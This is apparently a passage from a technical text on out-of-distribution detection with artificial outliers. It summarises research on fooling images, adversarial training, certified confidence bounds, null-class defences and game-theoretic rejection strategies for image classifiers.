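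The density-ratio identity implies that a reject class trained on artificial outliers addresses the right question, but only for an assumed OOD distribution. Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural remedy, but object that its training examples must represent the novelties that will occur, which is often unrealistic in applications such as autonomous driving.

This objection seems right as a warning against general claims, but it does not rule out useful generalisation. Li and colleagues themselves found that training on unrelated photographs improved detection on most of their tests with new classes. Ilyas and colleagues detected real road obstacles with a detector that had learned its extra class entirely from artificial objects. The criticism applies more strongly to detectors that use no outliers, and to the expectation that one set of outliers will work everywhere.

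### Checks for each problem

A team can check whether outliers are too easy by recording each one's weight, $P(\text{real} \mid x)$, during training. If 990 of 1,000 outliers have weights below 0.001 after the first epoch, the other ten probably supply most of the gradient. Low weights late in training are harder to interpret, because they also occur when the classifier has learned a good boundary. The team can also alter genuine examples in small steps and record how far they can move before the classifier rejects them.

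Rejection rates for each subgroup can reveal valid cases that the classifier treats as outliers. In the blood-sample example, the classifier would reject all 50 members of a held-out sample of patients with the trait, rather than the two or three expected at a 5% rejection rate. If nobody has collected data on a group, an expert has to inspect the artificial outliers and mark any that could be genuine. Data from a second clinic would also help. Generated images need a check of the object's class as well as its presence. Ilyas and colleagues had to check both because Stable Diffusion sometimes redrew the known object it was supposed to replace. Restoring those cases left them with 11% fewer outliers than they had tried to make.

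To test whether the classifier rejects images because of marks the generator leaves, the team can generate ordinary images of the known classes. If the classifier rejects 5% of real hens but 80% of generated ones, it is probably responding to those marks. A low rejection rate for generated hens is reassuring but not conclusive, because the unusual prompts or vectors used to make outliers may leave marks that ordinary generated images lack.

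Checking coverage requires a test like held-out-class validation, in which the team leaves out one kind of outlier at a time, trains on the others, and measures how often the classifier accepts the missing kind. The team can then add new kinds until these results stop improving, as they did after about 30 classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The test covers only the kinds of outliers that someone thought to generate or collect.

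## Inputs chosen by an attacker

Most of the tests described so far used inputs that nobody had designed to get past the classifier. An attacker can search for inputs that do get past it, so rare mistakes matter much more. If a classifier is confidently wrong on one input in a billion, a test on 10,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss those inputs, but an attacker needs to find only one.

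An attacker can search far from the data or close to it. A fooling input lies far from the data and looks meaningless to a person, yet the classifier confidently assigns it to a known class. The point (10, 0) in the two-cluster plane is an example. An adversarial example is a genuine input with small changes, sometimes too small to see, that make the classifier choose the wrong class. If the change to each of the 784 pixels in a digit image reduces the correct class's lead by only 0.005, together the changes turn a lead of 2 into a deficit of 1.9.

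Negatives sampled from distant empty regions do little to help a classifier reject adversarial examples. Nearly all pixels in a digit image are close to 0 or 1, so an image of uniform noise typically lies about $\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16$ units from it. An adversarial change of 0.1 to every pixel moves the image only 2.8 units.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made fooling images by simulated evolution. Their program altered images at random and kept those to which a network gave the highest confidence. Some images consisted of independent pixels and looked like television static, while others came from a generator that tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns. The median confidence of a network that classifies digits was 99.99% for both kinds. For a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the median was only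 22% for static but 88% for regular patterns, about the same as for natural photographs. Even with the outputs of three different networks averaged, the search found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retraining the network and searching again. With digits, the search still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds, when such images made up a quarter of the training set. With ImageNet, a single round using 9,000 fooling images reduced the network's median confidence in the images the search found from 88.1% to 11.7%.

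The researchers suspect that generated patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. In a further test, the retrained ImageNet network assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator to the fooling class, although people had bred these pictures to look like real objects. The network had evidently learned to recognise the generator's style, so the improvement may not extend to fooling images made in another way.

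### Training on the worst nearby point

Retraining adds negatives only where the last search happened to succeed. Hein and colleagues moved the search into training itself. They start from noise images $z$, half of them uniform noise and half training images with shuffled pixels, all of them blurred. Their simpler method adds the network's log-confidence on these images to the usual loss, much like a confidence loss. Adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET, replaces the value at each noise image with the largest value nearby:

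$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k\, \log P(k \mid u)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary classification loss on genuine images, and the condition under the first maximum keeps each pixel of $u$ within $\epsilon$ of the same pixel in $z$. Hein and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, so half of each batch is noise. They look for the worst $u$ by moving the noise image in 40 small steps that increase the confidence. The training step then lowers the confidence at the resulting point.

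The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 networks. The fourth row uses a 200-step search around each noise image, which is more thorough than the search in training.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Average loss on noise | Worst-case loss (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst point found near noise | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
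| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |

Training on the average loss reduced the network's confidence on noise to the minimum, but the search still found a high-confidence mistake close to almost every noise image. ACET removed nearly all of these mistakes, and its classification error was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. It did not help with the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, which look nothing like noise.

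The improvement on adversarial examples is surprising, since ACET never trains on them, but it is too small and uneven to serve as a defence. The house-number network accepted 28% of the adversarial examples, and the one trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 98%.

The theorem about confidence far from the data also applies to networks trained with ACET. In the earlier test with scaled noise images, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45. After the images were projected back into the permitted pixel range, the network was overconfident on only 3.4% of them. The house-number network was overconfident on 50.2%, so even within that range, some regions were too far from the training noise for ACET to fix.

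### Certified bounds

A search can miss the worst point, so a good result might only mean that the search was too weak. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) replaces the search with a proof. Its method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), calculates an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of an outlier, again measured by the largest change to any pixel. Training then minimises this limit.

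The calculation uses interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and an attacker may change each by 0.1:

1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The hidden layer computes $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both differences lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 0.2.
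3. Class A's lead over class B is $5(h_1 + h_2)$, which is therefore at most 2. The softmax function turns a lead of 2 into a confidence of 88%.

No permitted change can raise the confidence above 88%. The true maximum is 73%, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be positive, but the method does not account for this constraint. Such gaps can accumulate over many layers, so a network may be safe even when its bound is too loose to show it. Training the network on the bound tends to make the bound tight enough to be useful.

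GOOD produced the first models with guaranteed low confidence on images related to the original task. Its digit network matched or exceeded the best earlier results at rejecting handwritten letters, without having trained on letters. The models lost almost no classification accuracy, even on CIFAR-10. The guarantees also held on OOD datasets other than the training outliers.

The bound holds only near the outlier it was calculated for. GOOD therefore does not fix overconfidence at arbitrary distances from the training data, whereas the density models of Meinke and Hein do. A successor, ProoD, combines the two guarantees. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports that it does so with almost no loss in classification accuracy or ordinary OOD detection.

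The formula for an ideal network trained with the confidence loss suggests a way to combine a certificate with an accurate classifier. If $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ is provably at most $q$ throughout a neighbourhood, none of the $K$ classes can have a probability above $q + (1-q)/K$ there. With ten classes and $q = 0.1$, the limit is 19%. Only the part that separates real inputs from outliers then needs a certificate, so the classifier itself can be any network.

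### The null-class defence

GOOD and ACET deal with outliers that have been changed to look familiar, but a defence against adversarial examples has to deal with changes to genuine inputs. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, tried to do this with a reject class, or "null class". He argues that without one, the boundaries between the known classes run unnecessarily close to genuine images.

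In a toy problem with images of three pixels, negatives drawn from uniform noise were enough to enclose the known classes tightly. For handwritten digits, Roos used three kinds of negative:

- **Uniform noise.** Every pixel is random.
- **Mixed digits.** Each image is the average of two digits from different classes.
- **Shuffled digits.** The program cuts a digit into square tiles, from 1 to 14 pixels wide, and rearranges them.

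He trained networks with every combination of these negatives, which made up half of the training examples, and repeated the experiment 30 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 99%, slightly below the 99.23% of an ordinary network.

For each repetition, Roos made 1,000 adversarial images, stopping at the smallest change that made an ordinary network misclassify each image. Null-class networks whose only negatives were uniform noise gained little protection, as the distances calculated earlier suggest. Those trained on several kinds of negatives misclassified almost none of the images and assigned most of them to the null class.

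Roos attributes this mainly to the mixed digits. Real digits lie near the corners of the pixel cube, because most of their pixels are almost black or white. Small changes move them along the faces of the cube, where the averages of two digits also lie. If this explanation is right, the defence may work less well for photographs, which contain many intermediate shades. Roos did not test it on photographs.

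A more serious limitation is that Roos made all the attack images using the ordinary network, so the attacks did not take the defence into account. A real attacker would search for a change that avoids both the correct class and the null class. He calls for tests with stronger attack methods.

His results for large changes also suggest that the attack was weak. The best networks made almost no mistakes even when every pixel could change by up to 1, the full range from black to white. But an attacker with that much freedom can turn a 3 into a normal 8, which any working digit classifier will accept.

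Another weakness of the defence is that the best networks sent nearly all images with changes above 0.1 to the null class, including many that a person could easily read. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from reading a valid document would therefore succeed.

### Detecting an attack and classifying through it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is ignored, a classifier can withstand attacks twice as large when it may reject adversarial examples instead of recovering their correct class.

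If an attacker can change every pixel of a digit image by 0.5, they can turn any digit into the same uniformly grey image, and no classifier can give that image two different labels. A detector can still reject it. Detection becomes impossible only when the changes reach 1, because the attacker can then turn one genuine digit into another, and this difference between 0.5 and 1 is the source of the factor of two.

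Tramèr calls a detector robust on a genuine input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, gives either the correct class or a rejection. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on the possibly altered input $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that it accepts, and use the class of that input.

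Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 will succeed, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds lies within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, where the detector never gives a wrong class, so the answer is correct.

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector for distance $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently classified input within $\epsilon/2$. This detector may reject some unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right.

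Both searches are intractable for a deep network, so Tramèr uses the result mainly to check whether published claims are plausible. For example, one paper claimed that its CIFAR-10 detector had 75% robust accuracy against changes with a total length of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that length, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of the 14 defences he examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than the state of the art. He thinks the claims were too high mainly because most of these defences were tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the defence. Other researchers later broke many of them.

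Any of these claims could be true under the theorem, but a detector that good would imply a breakthrough in robust classification. The theorem also leaves open whether unlimited computing time could make classification more robust. Tramèr doubts that it would help much, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data, not computation, limits robust classifiers.

The factor of two means that detectors can still withstand larger changes than classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector had 37% against changes twice as large. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, and the detector runs efficiently.

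The result covers only small changes to genuine inputs, so it does not limit the detection of fooling images, which have no genuine input nearby whose class one could recover. It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Attacks that paste a patch onto an image are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed, which does not obey that inequality.

### An opponent who knows the data distribution

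An intruder may not need to alter an input if the system accepts some behaviour that the intruder can imitate. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe this situation as a game. A learner knows the distribution $P$ of genuine inputs and chooses which inputs to reject, aiming to reject as many attacks as possible while rejecting at most a share $\delta$ of genuine inputs. An opponent who knows $P$ and the learner's rule then chooses a distribution $Q$ of attacks.

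Uniform sampling leads the classifier to reject the inputs with the lowest density, which is often a good strategy. Suppose genuine users produce four events with probabilities 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.82, and the classifier may reject at most a fraction $\delta = 0.1$ of genuine inputs. It can reject either the two rarest events or the third one, since both options reject 0.09 of genuine inputs. If attacks are spread evenly over the four events, rejecting the two rarest stops half of them, while rejecting the third stops only a quarter.

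El-Yaniv and Nisenson also give an example where the strategy fails. Let the probabilities be 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, again with $\delta = 0.1$. The learner can reject the first event or the second, but not both. If the opponent must use $Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97)$, rejecting the first event stops 1% of attacks and rejecting the second stops 2%. Rejecting the second is also best against any opponent who always uses it more than the first. An intruder who has watched legitimate users might well do this, because the natural way to get in is to imitate common behaviour.

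They prove that low-density rejection is the best deterministic strategy in the worst case if the opponent's options meet two conditions:

- Take any two events that are not equally common among genuine users. If the opponent can favour the commoner one, another option must favour the rarer one by at least as much and leave all other events unchanged.
- If two events are equally common among genuine users, the opponent can swap their attack probabilities.

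The example with three events fails the first condition because the opponent cannot favour the rarest event. A similar result holds for continuous data, with the volume of regions replacing the number of events.

For continuous data, El-Yaniv and Nisenson also give an algorithm that approaches low-density rejection as the sample grows. It divides the space into a grid, rejects everything in cells without training data, and draws artificial outliers uniformly from the remaining cells. This avoids wasting points on remote regions, but the guarantee can require an enormous sample. With 1,000 normally distributed points in 20 dimensions, a standard deviation of 1 and the cell size they suggest, nearly every new genuine input would land in an empty cell and be rejected.

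If the opponent can choose any distribution $Q$, no deterministic rule works, because the opponent can always attack with inputs that the learner accepts. The learner's best strategy is to reject every input with the same probability $\delta$, which stops a fraction $\delta$ of the attacks. A useful game must therefore restrict the opponent, for example by requiring the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ to exceed some minimum.

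**Random rejection.** Rejecting at random can also help against a restricted opponent. Suppose three events have probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the opponent cannot use the common event. A deterministic learner can reject only one of the rare events, so the opponent always gets in with the other. A learner who rejects each rare event half of the time also stays within the limit but stops half of the attacks. In simulations with 50 events and $\delta = 0.05$, El-Yaniv and Nisenson found that the best random strategy let through significantly fewer attacks than the best deterministic one, except when $Q$ had to be very different from $P$. When $Q$ could be close to $P$, both strategies were ineffective. The game counts each attack separately, but an intruder who can try the same event five times against a 50% chance of rejection gets in at least once 97% of the time.
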